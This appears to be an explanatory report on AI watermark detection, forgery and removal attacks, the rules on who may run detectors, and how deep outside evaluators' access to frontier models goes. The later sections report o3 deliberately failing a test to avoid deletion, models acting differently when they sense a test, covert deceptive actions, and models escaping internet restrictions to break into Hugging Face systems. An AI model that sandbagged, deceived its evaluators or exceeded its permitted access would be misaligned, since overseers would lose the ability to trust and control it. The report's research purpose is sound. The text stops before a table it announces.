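Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet* that many proposals for text watermarks don't specify who may add a mark or check for one. They propose an alternative for cases where the person checking controls part of the prompt, as someone might when testing whether an online correspondent is a bot. It doesn't help with an essay or image that has already been made.

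### Signed records that anyone can check

People can already check one kind of provenance record, signed file metadata, without a secret key. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the leading standard. According to *SoK*, a survey of AI watermarking by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), the coalition grew out of two projects whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and the New York Times. Anthropic attaches a C2PA record to supported image files that Claude produces, and camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard.

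The software that creates or edits a file writes a record of the file's origin and history. It computes a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the content changes, and signs the record. Anyone can then confirm who signed the record and that the content still matches it. Unlimited checking does no harm because checking requires only the public key.

The record is stored beside the image data, however, and is easily lost. OpenAI warns that uploading, downloading, editing, converting or sharing a file can remove it, so a file without a record may have lost it by accident or never had one. Plain text copied from a chatbot cannot carry such metadata. A watermark in an image can survive many everyday changes, but checking for it, unlike checking the record, normally requires a secret.

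### Putting the signature in the content

Researchers have tried to combine these strengths by hiding a signature in the content. For text, Fairoze et al. designed a watermark that anyone can check but only the model's provider can add. It survives editing only as long as the signature remains in the text, so an editor can destroy it without rewriting everything.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for images. A digital image stores the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. In the paper's first scheme, the developer ignores the last binary digit of every number, signs what remains, and hides the signature in those last digits. No number changes by more than 1, so the image looks the same, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. But ordinary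 compression alters the last digits and breaks the signature.

Their second scheme is meant to survive such changes.

1. A neural network turns the image into a short numerical description, which should stay nearly the same if someone compresses or resizes the image.
2. The developer signs the description with its secret key.
3. A conventional watermark hides the description and the signature in the image.
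4. Anyone can later extract both, check the signature with the public key, and run the same network on the image to see whether the signed description still fits.

Fairoze and colleagues proved that this works if each component works as intended. The signature does, but the network in steps 1 and 4 does not. Everyone needs a copy of the network to run the check, and an attacker with a copy can make tiny changes to an image until its description matches that of a completely different one. A signed description from a genuine AI image would then also match a forgery.

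The team tested leading networks of this kind on pairs of images, some of which were altered versions of the same picture. One network scored 0.986 on ordinary pairs, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. After attacks that changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, it scored 0.057, getting nearly every comparison backwards. Better networks resisted attack somewhat more, but the team could efficiently break every one it tested. Apple had a similar problem in 2021 with NeuralHash, a network that ran on users' own devices to recognise images of child abuse. Researchers soon made different images produce the same result.

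Space is a smaller obstacle. A signature of normal strength takes at least 384 bits, and one publicly available image watermark could hold only about 200. A developer could instead embed a short reference and store the signature in a database, but then nobody could check an image while the database was offline. Even if this worked, the watermark is guaranteed to survive only accidental changes, so someone might still be able to remove it deliberately.

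### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a compromise for text. The model uses a public and a private key, picking one at random to determine each word. The provider publishes a detector for the public key and keeps the private key for itself and perhaps a few trusted partners. Either key is enough to detect the watermark, although each detects only part of the signal.

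Suppose a marked text has 125 matches with both the public and the private key. Someone uses the public detector to remove the mark and lowers the public count to 101. Their edits also accidentally disturb some of the private matches, so the private count might fall to 118. In an untouched text, at each word, the difference between the two keys' scores is equally likely to favor either key. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, the provider's software randomly reverses the signs of these differences 50,000 times and counts how often the total gap is as large as the real one. If that almost never happens, someone has probably tampered with the text. A forger leaves the opposite gap, with a high public score and a low private one.

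When attackers replaced words until the public mark was far below the threshold, 99.3% of their texts fooled the provider's combined check of both keys, but only 0.6% also got past the tampering test. More careful attackers did better. With full access to the public detector's scores, the best removal by rephrasing succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for rephrasing without a detector. The best forgery by changing words succeeded 44.7% of the time. Milis and colleagues describe the provider's liability as "real but bounded", which is fair for removal, since rephrasing already works well without a detector. Forgery is a more serious problem, because the best method passes the private check almost half the time and people would treat that check as conclusive.

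Careful attackers who got only yes-or-no answers did about as well at removing the watermark as attackers with no detector, and Milis and colleagues expect a real service to give only such answers. But then the "public" key has to stay on the provider's server, and users must still trust the provider's answer. If the provider publishes the key so that anyone can run the detector, forgers also get the detailed scores. The two-key design makes open detection safer, but the provider must still choose between independent checking and protection against forgery. The design also depends on the private key staying secret.

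### Keeping the detector private and reporting forgeries

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) keeps detection private and addresses forgery instead. Many image generators start from a grid of random numbers and gradually turn it into a picture. Some watermarks use a secret key to choose which numbers are positive and which are negative. A forger with one marked image can estimate its starting numbers and reuse them to make a different picture that carries a valid mark. The forger needs neither the key nor access to a detector.

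The new scheme, Tripwire-WM, uses the sizes of the starting numbers to store a 128-bit summary of what the image shows. The generator makes a draft, summarises it, then makes the final image with the summary built in, which roughly doubles generation time. The detector recovers the starting numbers, reads the summary and compares it with the picture. If the mark is valid but the summary doesn't match the picture, the verdict is "forged". The other verdicts are "watermarked", "unwatermarked" and "unverified", the last for genuine images so heavily processed that the detector can't read the summary.

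In tests that used captions of everyday photographs as prompts, existing watermarks without this protection accepted about 96% of new pictures that a forger generated from a marked image's starting numbers. Tripwire-WM accepted fewer than 2% and reported about 94% as forged. It also caught all 100 attempts to put the mark on a real photograph using the same image model, and accepted at least 99% of genuine marked images. With more varied prompts, it accepted 11% to 13% of the generated forgeries, mostly when their subject resembled the original's. Blurring, compression and similar changes caused false alarms on at most 1% of genuine images, while one earlier forgery detector raised an alarm on over 95% of blurred ones.

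The results assume that forgers cannot query the detector. Both the key and the network that summarises the images must stay secret. This falls short of Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should need to be secret, and the network's secrecy has no mathematical guarantee. The publicly checkable scheme from 2025 also compares an image with a hidden description of it, and it failed because attackers could study the network that produced the description. Wang and colleagues avoid that attack by hiding the network. An owner could entrust the key and the network to an independent provenance service, which could check images for journalists or regulators. But if the service answered unlimited queries from anyone, forgers would gain the access that these tests ruled out.

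## Who may check content for AI watermarks today?

Anyone can now upload an image, video or recording to a website to check whether it carries a watermark from Google, OpenAI or a few other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also run detectors for text, but only approved organisations may use them. European rules, the most detailed yet on who should have a detector, allow this difference in access.

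### The European code

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must mark the audio, images, video and text that their AI systems generate so that software can recognise it. The duty began on August 2, 2026, for new systems and on December 2 for systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by six independent experts and published in June 2026, sets out how a company can comply. The Commission explains that signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy regulators by other means. On November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

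Media files normally need two marks, a signed record and a watermark. Text copied from a chatbot can carry only a watermark, and very short text needs none. A company must give people a way to check each kind of mark it uses. It may run an online service, supply a program, or publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector. If a watermark uses a secret key, only the online service keeps that key private.

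The general public must be able to use the detector for any content it might see. A company may limit access only where few people will see the content and effective safeguards stop it from spreading, as with some professional tools. Checking is free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups can always make unlimited requests for free.

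That last promise is hard to reconcile with the Code's security advice, which encourages companies to limit the rate of requests. A thief who took over a newsroom's account would be in a good position to remove watermarks. A company can still verify who is making requests and watch for suspicious patterns, such as hundreds of slightly different copies of one picture.

The main exception to public access is for text. The European Commission's Code lets companies restrict detectors for free-form text, meaning plain text outside a file such as a PDF, because these detectors are less reliable and their results could mislead people. Companies must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, from the same groups that get unlimited free checks. The restriction is supposed to last only until better detectors become standard, but the Code sets no end date and no error rate at which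 a text detector counts as good enough. A company that prefers secrecy could therefore keep its detector closed for years. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years.

Anyone who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result. The copy includes a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time, so a newspaper can later prove what result it received for that exact file, though not that the result was correct. The company must delete the file immediately after the check and may not use it for anything else, but it may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security.

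Each kind of watermark needs its own detector, and someone with a picture of unknown origin might have to try dozens. By February 2, 2027, companies that have signed the Code must make their detectors work together in at least one of four ways:

1. A common access method, so that one tool can send a request to the right company's detector and interpret the answer.
2. A "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use.
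3. A shared detector run by a group of signatories, which any other signatory can join.
4. Another method that achieves comparable results.

### When a company closes its detector

Under the European Commission's Code, a company may replace a detector if the new one works at least as well and can still read the old marks. If the company retires a detector without replacing it, for example because it goes out of business, it must make the detector available to market surveillance authorities, the regulators who check that products sold in the EU follow its rules. They can then test content that the company's system made in earlier years, subject to safeguards for confidentiality and security.

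This is a form of key escrow that begins only when the company leaves. Under the Clipper plan, the US government would have held spare keys from the day each chip was made. Under the European rule, regulators receive nothing to store while the company is still running its detector, so thieves have no second copy to steal. Regulators can ask for access to the detector to check compliance, but the company can provide that access without giving them a copy.

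The timing is also the rule's weakness, because a bankrupt company may already have lost the engineers who understood the detector, and creditors may control its computers. Regulators might discover the problem only when the handover failed. An advance deposit would avoid this but would also create the kind of valuable target that critics of key escrow warned about.

Handing over the detector doesn't preserve public access either. The Code lets regulators check old content "where necessary", but it doesn't oblige them to check files for a newspaper or a citizen. With most secret-key watermarks, a regulator that can detect the mark can also forge it. A government that wanted to discredit a genuine recording could add the defunct company's watermark and announce that the recording was fake, and nobody would be left at the company to contradict it. Regulators could reduce this danger by splitting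 the key between two authorities, as the designers of Clipper planned. Signed file records avoid the problem because checking them requires only a public key.

### What the companies offer

Google began testing its SynthID Detector with journalists and researchers in 2025 and opened it to everyone in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that users sign in and upload an image, video or audio file. The website looks for SynthID watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Apple will join soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The website reports whether it found a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments carry one. Google limits the number of checks per day and forbids bulk checking by software.

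This is close to the closed portal that Deng, Nakra and Wu recommended. But the daily limits would be too strict for a newsroom checking a large archive. Google would have to offer such groups another form of access to meet the Code's commitment to unlimited checks.

OpenAI has its own public website, which checks images, audio and PDFs for OpenAI's marks. If an OpenAI image has a SynthID watermark, someone who distrusts OpenAI's answer can also check the image with Google. This second opinion is limited, since both companies rely on Google's watermarking technology and might make the same mistake. OpenAI also lets developers build the check into their own software, within usage limits. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators can apply for higher limits, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

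Access to OpenAI's text detector is much harder to get. In the EU, ChatGPT marks its text with a watermark called textGrain, and business customers elsewhere can switch it on for text they generate through OpenAI's programming interface. Only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use the detector, and OpenAI decides case by case. OpenAI says this limit is consistent with its obligations, but the Code's list of experts also includes police, regulators, media and fact-checkers. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders study the method, but they would still need the secret key to check ChatGPT's text.

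Anthropic's rules are closer to the Code. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of Anthropic's text detector that is open to regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses can also use it if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. Everyone has to apply, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

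Anthropic offers a public checker for signed files. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the tool runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the user's device. Other software that supports the same C2PA standard can also read a file's record, so people could still check files that had kept their records if Anthropic closed its website.

### California's changing law

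California requires companies to provide public checking tools for images, video and audio, but not for text. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally required providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool that accepted uploads and web links and that other software could use. Providers could limit access only to deal with "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of their systems. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) reports that these duties began on August 2 and that each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, with each day counted as a separate violation.

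The law changed again within two months. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), an amendment called SB 1000 took effect on September 30 and removed the million-user threshold, so small developers whose systems are publicly accessible in California now have to comply too. A California State Assembly analysis written before the bill passed described renaming the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because these tools look for marks that a company has added and can't recognise AI content in general.

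In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led the work on the European detection rules described them as aligned with California's. The two are broadly aligned on media files, but Europe also covers text. California has gone further in involving online platforms. Starting January 1, 2027, a 2025 amendment requires large social networks, search engines and similar services to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and show users what they find. Users would then learn about a mark without having to suspect a picture and upload it for checking.

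### How error rates affect access

A detector with a low error rate can still produce many false accusations if few of the files it checks carry a mark. In Google DeepMind's own test, a version of the SynthID image watermark for outside partners had a detection rate of 99.72% under worst-case alterations, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. The test did not cover the public website, for which Rijo found no published error rates. Google counts about a million SynthID checks a day across its services. If all of them had the error rates from the test and a tenth of the files were marked, the daily results would be

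100,000 × 0.9972 = 99,720 correct detections,

900,000 × 0.001 = 900 false alarms.

About 99% of positive results would be correct. If only 1% of the files were watermarked, there would be 9,972 correct detections and 990 false alarms, so the share of correct positives would fall to 91%.

Text detectors make more mistakes. OpenAI tested textGrain in the EU's 24 official languages, using a threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in 69.0% of marked Spanish texts but only 42.2% of Romanian ones. The table applies the same calculation to a million checks.

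| What people check | Share with a mark | Correct detections | False alarms | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (SynthID partner version) | 10% | 99,720 | 900 | 99.1% |
| Images (SynthID partner version) | 1% | 9,972 | 990 | 91.0% |
| Spanish text (textGrain) | 10% | 69,000 | 9,000 | 88.5% |
| Spanish text (textGrain) | 1% | 6,900 | 9,900 | 41.1% |
| Romanian text (textGrain) | 10% | 42,200 | 9,000 | 82.4% |
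| Romanian text (textGrain) | 1% | 4,220 | 9,900 | 29.9% |

OpenAI has since strengthened the watermark in languages where the detection rate was below 60%, so the Romanian figures should now be better. It could also choose a stricter threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms but miss more marked texts.

These numbers give some support to the European exception for text. If anyone could check any paragraph, many people would treat a positive result as proof, even though most positive results could be wrong where marked text is rare. An expert is more likely to know this and to look for other evidence.

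Expert status doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, though. The Code lists schools and universities as experts, and they are among the organisations most likely to check large amounts of honest work. A university that tested 10,000 essays written without AI, at OpenAI's 1% threshold, would wrongly flag about 100 students. Those students couldn't use the detector to see how it treats their other writing. A fact-checker who tests one suspicious article has better reason to trust a positive result than a university that scans every essay, because the article was already more likely to be marked.

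Rules about use would therefore help more than a list of approved organisations. A company could forbid routine scanning of text, as Google forbids bulk checks of media, and show the false-alarm rate beside every result. A university could give accused students the signed result and refuse to punish anyone on it alone. The European Commission's Code requires companies to measure their error rates and present results clearly, but it sets no maximum error rate. Companies may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist.

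### What marks can reveal about a source

Watermarks could also help someone identify an anonymous author or a journalist's source. OpenAI's watermarks contain no details about the user or the prompt, and Anthropic's signed records don't identify the user. But someone who combines several marks from the same person can learn more than they could from one.

Suppose an anonymous critic publishes ten short posts, each too short for a reliable test. In the simple watermark described earlier, 26 favoured words out of 40 gave a score of only 1.9. Ten posts with that proportion contain 260 favoured words out of 400, for a score of

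(260 − 200) / √(400 × ½ × ½) = 6,

which chance would produce about once in a billion texts. Someone with access to the detector could conclude that the critic used a particular chatbot. If the mark was ChatGPT's, the critic was probably in the EU, since ChatGPT doesn't normally mark text elsewhere. Text from one of OpenAI's business customers could be an exception.

Signed records can be more revealing because they contain more information. OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a record for an image that gives the model and the time of creation to the second. Suppose an image generator has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them make an image in any given second. If the company keeps a log of when each account made images, the time on one leaked image narrows the search to 1,000 accounts. A second image from the same person gives another list of 1,000. By chance, the number of other accounts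 on both lists would average only

1,000 × 1,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.01.

Two images would usually be enough for the company, or police who obtained its logs, to find the source. A member of the public couldn't do this without the logs.

Several rules are meant to limit this danger. The California Legislature's 2024 text barred detection tools from showing provenance data that could identify a user. But it also required each file to carry a unique identifier where feasible, and a company could use that identifier to trace the file to an account if it had recorded the two together. Under the European Commission's Code, a company that chooses to log its system's output for detection must protect journalists' sources, give users control over the logs and delete them once they have served their purpose. The Code creates no general duty to record prompts or conversations. But these rules apply to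 logs kept for detection, and a company may have other records for billing or security that show who used its system and when.

Police are among the groups that get unlimited free checks, and the Code doesn't require a court order for that access, although other laws may. A detector gives police far less than an escrowed encryption key would have, because it only tests content they already have. Mass scanning would still be a poor way to find suspects, because checking ten million human-written messages at a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 100,000.

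### What a check can reveal about a journalist

A reporter who receives a leaked recording may want to check whether it is genuine before publishing it. Uploading it to a detector reveals it to the company that runs the detector. Google's website requires users to sign in, so Google could connect the recording with a named account. This matters most when the leak is about the company running the detector or one of its partners.

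Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload after returning a result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. This signature is a short fingerprint of the file that may allow the same recording to be recognised again. The European Code allows companies to keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse, and Google could argue that the signature qualifies. But a fingerprint reveals more than an ordinary traffic log, because it can confirm which recording someone checked.

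The strongest protection is to keep the file on the reporter's own device, as Anthropic's checker for signed records does. The European Commission's Code also encourages, but doesn't require, companies to accept a derived version of a file that doesn't reveal its meaning, where this is technically feasible. Otherwise the reporter has to rely on the company's promise to delete the upload. Regulators can investigate whether it does, but the reporter can't check.

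The choice among the four ways of linking detectors also affects how many companies see a file. With a public signpost, the reporter's own software can identify the right detector and contact only that one. With a common access method but no signpost, the software might send the recording to several companies until one recognised its mark. Under the Code, companies that use this method should avoid unnecessary requests when a signpost or something similar is available.

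Publishing the signed result could expose a newspaper's source, because the result includes a hash of the exact file. Anyone with an identical copy can use the hash to confirm that the newspaper had the same file. An employer that had given each employee a slightly different copy could then find out who leaked it. A newspaper that wants to protect its source should keep the signed result private unless it needs the result to defend the story.

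A leaked file may well have lost its signed record, leaving only a watermark to check. A reporter could test for the watermark privately only if the company released its detector as a program, which forgers could then study too.

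## How deep must an evaluator's access go before its result counts as evidence?

A watermark detector checks for one thing in a few seconds. Testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes days or weeks, and an evaluator who finds nothing has to explain why the result doesn't just mean they didn't look hard enough. That explanation depends largely on how deep their access to the model was.

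### What each level of access permits

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers. The company may also supply things the public doesn't get, such as a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse, a way to turn off the filters, or the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). An evaluator with these can ask the model 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus and grade the answers, while a member of the public would mostly get refusals.

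Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's calculations and some power to change it. For example, the evaluator may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, a black-box evaluator who asks 100 times will typically be off by

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046,

or about 5 percentage points. A grey-box evaluator can read the 30% directly, provided the model answers without reasoning first. Grey-box evaluators can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. If a few hundred examples raise its score sharply, it probably had much of the knowledge already.

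White-box access lets the evaluator view and change everything inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these over many tests, average them again over many ordinary conversations, and subtract one from the other. The difference gives them a probe, a way to measure how test-like a new text looks to the model. They can also use it to steer the model, a technique described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), by changing the activations while the model works:

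new activations = old activations + α × (test average − conversation average).

With a negative α, the model should treat a test more like an ordinary conversation, and the evaluator can see whether its behaviour changes. A grey-box evaluator may be able to read some activations but can't alter them.

Researchers define the levels of access differently. Brundage and colleagues classify the ability to remove a model's safeguards as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box. An evaluator's report should therefore list what the evaluator could do.

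### Why finding nothing proves little

An evaluator with an ordinary account can disprove a claim that a model can't help with a dangerous task by getting it to produce one working set of instructions. Failing to get them is much weaker evidence for the claim, because safeguards may be hiding the ability. Testing a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, solves much of this problem without access to the model's internals.

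The evaluator may also not have tried hard enough. The same model can perform very differently depending on the instructions and tools around it, and a patient attacker can keep trying different ones without a deadline. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

Finally, the model may notice the test and hold back. Underperforming on purpose is called sandbagging, and it can ruin an otherwise good test. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and uses a test that would find it 95% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to

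0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1%.

But if the model recognises the test 80% of the time and hides the ability whenever it does, the test would find the ability only 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time. The same clean result would then leave the chance that the model has the ability at about 17%, so the evaluator would have learned almost nothing.

An evaluator can estimate how often a test would detect a hidden ability by running it on copies of the model trained to hide an ability they are known to have. Making these copies requires fine-tuning, so black-box access isn't enough unless the company prepares them.

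### Models that notice the test

Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use, then asked 12 models which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time and the weakest about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

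This experiment measured what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it. It needed no access to the models' internals, so an outside evaluator can use the same method to find out whether a particular test is easy to spot.

Other experiments suggest that some models do act on it. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model. A hidden note said that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and deliberately submitted a failing set. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' chains of thought, but this method may not work for long. According to O'Brien, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time,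 up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with AVERI, the organisation where Miles Brundage works, builds its argument on this problem. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, activations, and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune the model. If a company can steer its model to make it less aware of tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

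The article cites these measurements:

- In Apollo's project with OpenAI, researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that mentioned a possible test. Its rate of covert actions, a form of deceptive behaviour, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.
- Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words.
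- With a newer tool that describes activations in plain language, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model had never mentioned it.
- When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

The o3 experiment is the clearest evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, because the researchers changed only what the model had written about it. They edited text rather than activations, so an evaluator could repeat the experiment if the company let them rewrite the chain of thought. That is more than ordinary black-box access but much less than a full view of the model. The Mythos figures are a better argument for white-box access, because anyone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of the awareness Anthropic found.

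Apollo specialises in detecting deception and tests models for the leading developers before release, so wider access would make its services more useful. But most of the measurements come from Anthropic or from joint work with OpenAI, and neither company has an obvious reason to exaggerate how unreliable tests of its own models are.

Apollo's argument is also about loss of control, meaning AI systems acting outside anyone's control, so it mainly concerns how a model behaves when it detects no oversight. It applies less directly to a model's knowledge of viruses. An evaluator who suspects that a model is withholding such knowledge can try to bring it out by fine-tuning, without examining its activations.

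### Errors in white-box tests

White-box tests can also be wrong. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined the probes that researchers use to measure a model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes from prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the tasks identical.

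The wording affected the scores far more than the model did. In one family of four models, larger models looked more aware of tests under some wordings (a correlation of 0.94 between size and score) and less aware under others (−0.82). Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Part of the problem was that the tests in the standard set of examples differ superficially from the real conversations. A probe that contained no information about testing could still reproduce a substantial part of the published scores.

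Noël studied small open models and doesn't claim that models are unaware of tests. The result mainly undermines single-wording comparisons between models. An evaluator could use many wordings and report all the scores, but a company that reported only one score could choose the wording that made its model look best.

Steering can also give false reassurance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that probes found a strong difference between tests and ordinary use inside open models, but that steering at a single layer barely changed their behavior. The researchers then steered at several layers at once. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that awareness of the test made no difference, when in fact the intervention was too weak.

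### What "appropriate" access could mean in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. It mentions three standards that could count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Standard in the Code | Model access | Information | Time |
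|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control of filters | Topics left out of the training data, the model's standing instructions, short statements about the company's own tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | State of the art | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds a detailed account of how the company tested the model | At least 20 business days |
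| AL3 | More innovative | Adds full view and control of activations, and custom training methods | Adds full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

AL1 would suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk, AL2 a model with much greater abilities than the last, and AL3 a case where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result. These levels are the researchers' reading of the Code, not official EU rules. The researchers admit that the Code is open to interpretation and that they could study only access that companies had made public.

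Companies often gave evaluators less access than the lowest level, AL1, requires. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AL1 calls for at least four times as long. Evaluators also received little technical information and often could not verify what they received. The evaluation group METR, for example, had to rely on OpenAI's statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. No company appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires.

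Government testers sometimes got deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with information about known weaknesses and the filters' scores. Charnock and colleagues think companies can already provide AL2 access, though deeper access also exposes more secrets.

More of one kind of access can't always make up for less of another. An evaluator with only a week may not have time to read a thick file of test reports. Seeing the model's word probabilities saves some time, because the evaluator doesn't have to repeat questions as often. But even the entire training dataset may not reveal a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. White-box methods have a better chance of finding one.

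### Why the auditor should examine the company too

The EU access levels describe what access an evaluator gets. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support and cover the company as well as its models.

| Level of assurance | What auditors get | Duration | What they could conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
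| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, chain of thought, some internal documents | A few weeks | They found no sign that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, sample logs, safety records, staff interviews | Months | They reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rules | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
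| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Years | The company trained no undisclosed model above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Continuous | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supplies |

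At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. At AAL-2, they also confirm that the model they tested is the one in service. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

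They want auditors to examine the whole company because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the risk. The company may have a riskier model, such as an internal tool with broader permissions than the public product. It may loosen a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm inside software that makes it carry out a long series of steps. A company may also protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, which would let a thief bypass the safeguards the auditors tested.

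During internal testing at OpenAI, models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even white-box access to the final version would not have helped if evaluators got it only after the break-in.

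### How access has changed since 2024

The argument for going beyond black-box access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2024. They argued that asking a model questions was an unreliable way to find backdoors and ways around its safeguards, and that companies could allow deeper access while protecting their secrets. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator testing white-box access on a closed model.

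Since then, evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give outsiders employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The employee could not have tested that system by questioning a model from outside.

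METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it, and they could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

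In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of that promise. Most outside tests of frontier models have still gone through an interface that lets evaluators query the model remotely.

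### What an evaluator could write

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that new access produces useful results. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests checking exactly what is being claimed, what the test measured, and what shows that the test supports the claim. An evaluator with full access to a model can still run a poor test, or run a good one and describe it so vaguely that nobody can tell what it showed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, kind of access and terms of evaluation.

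The table shows what an evaluator could honestly write about the claim "this model gives no meaningful help with a dangerous task" if they found nothing alarming at any level of access.
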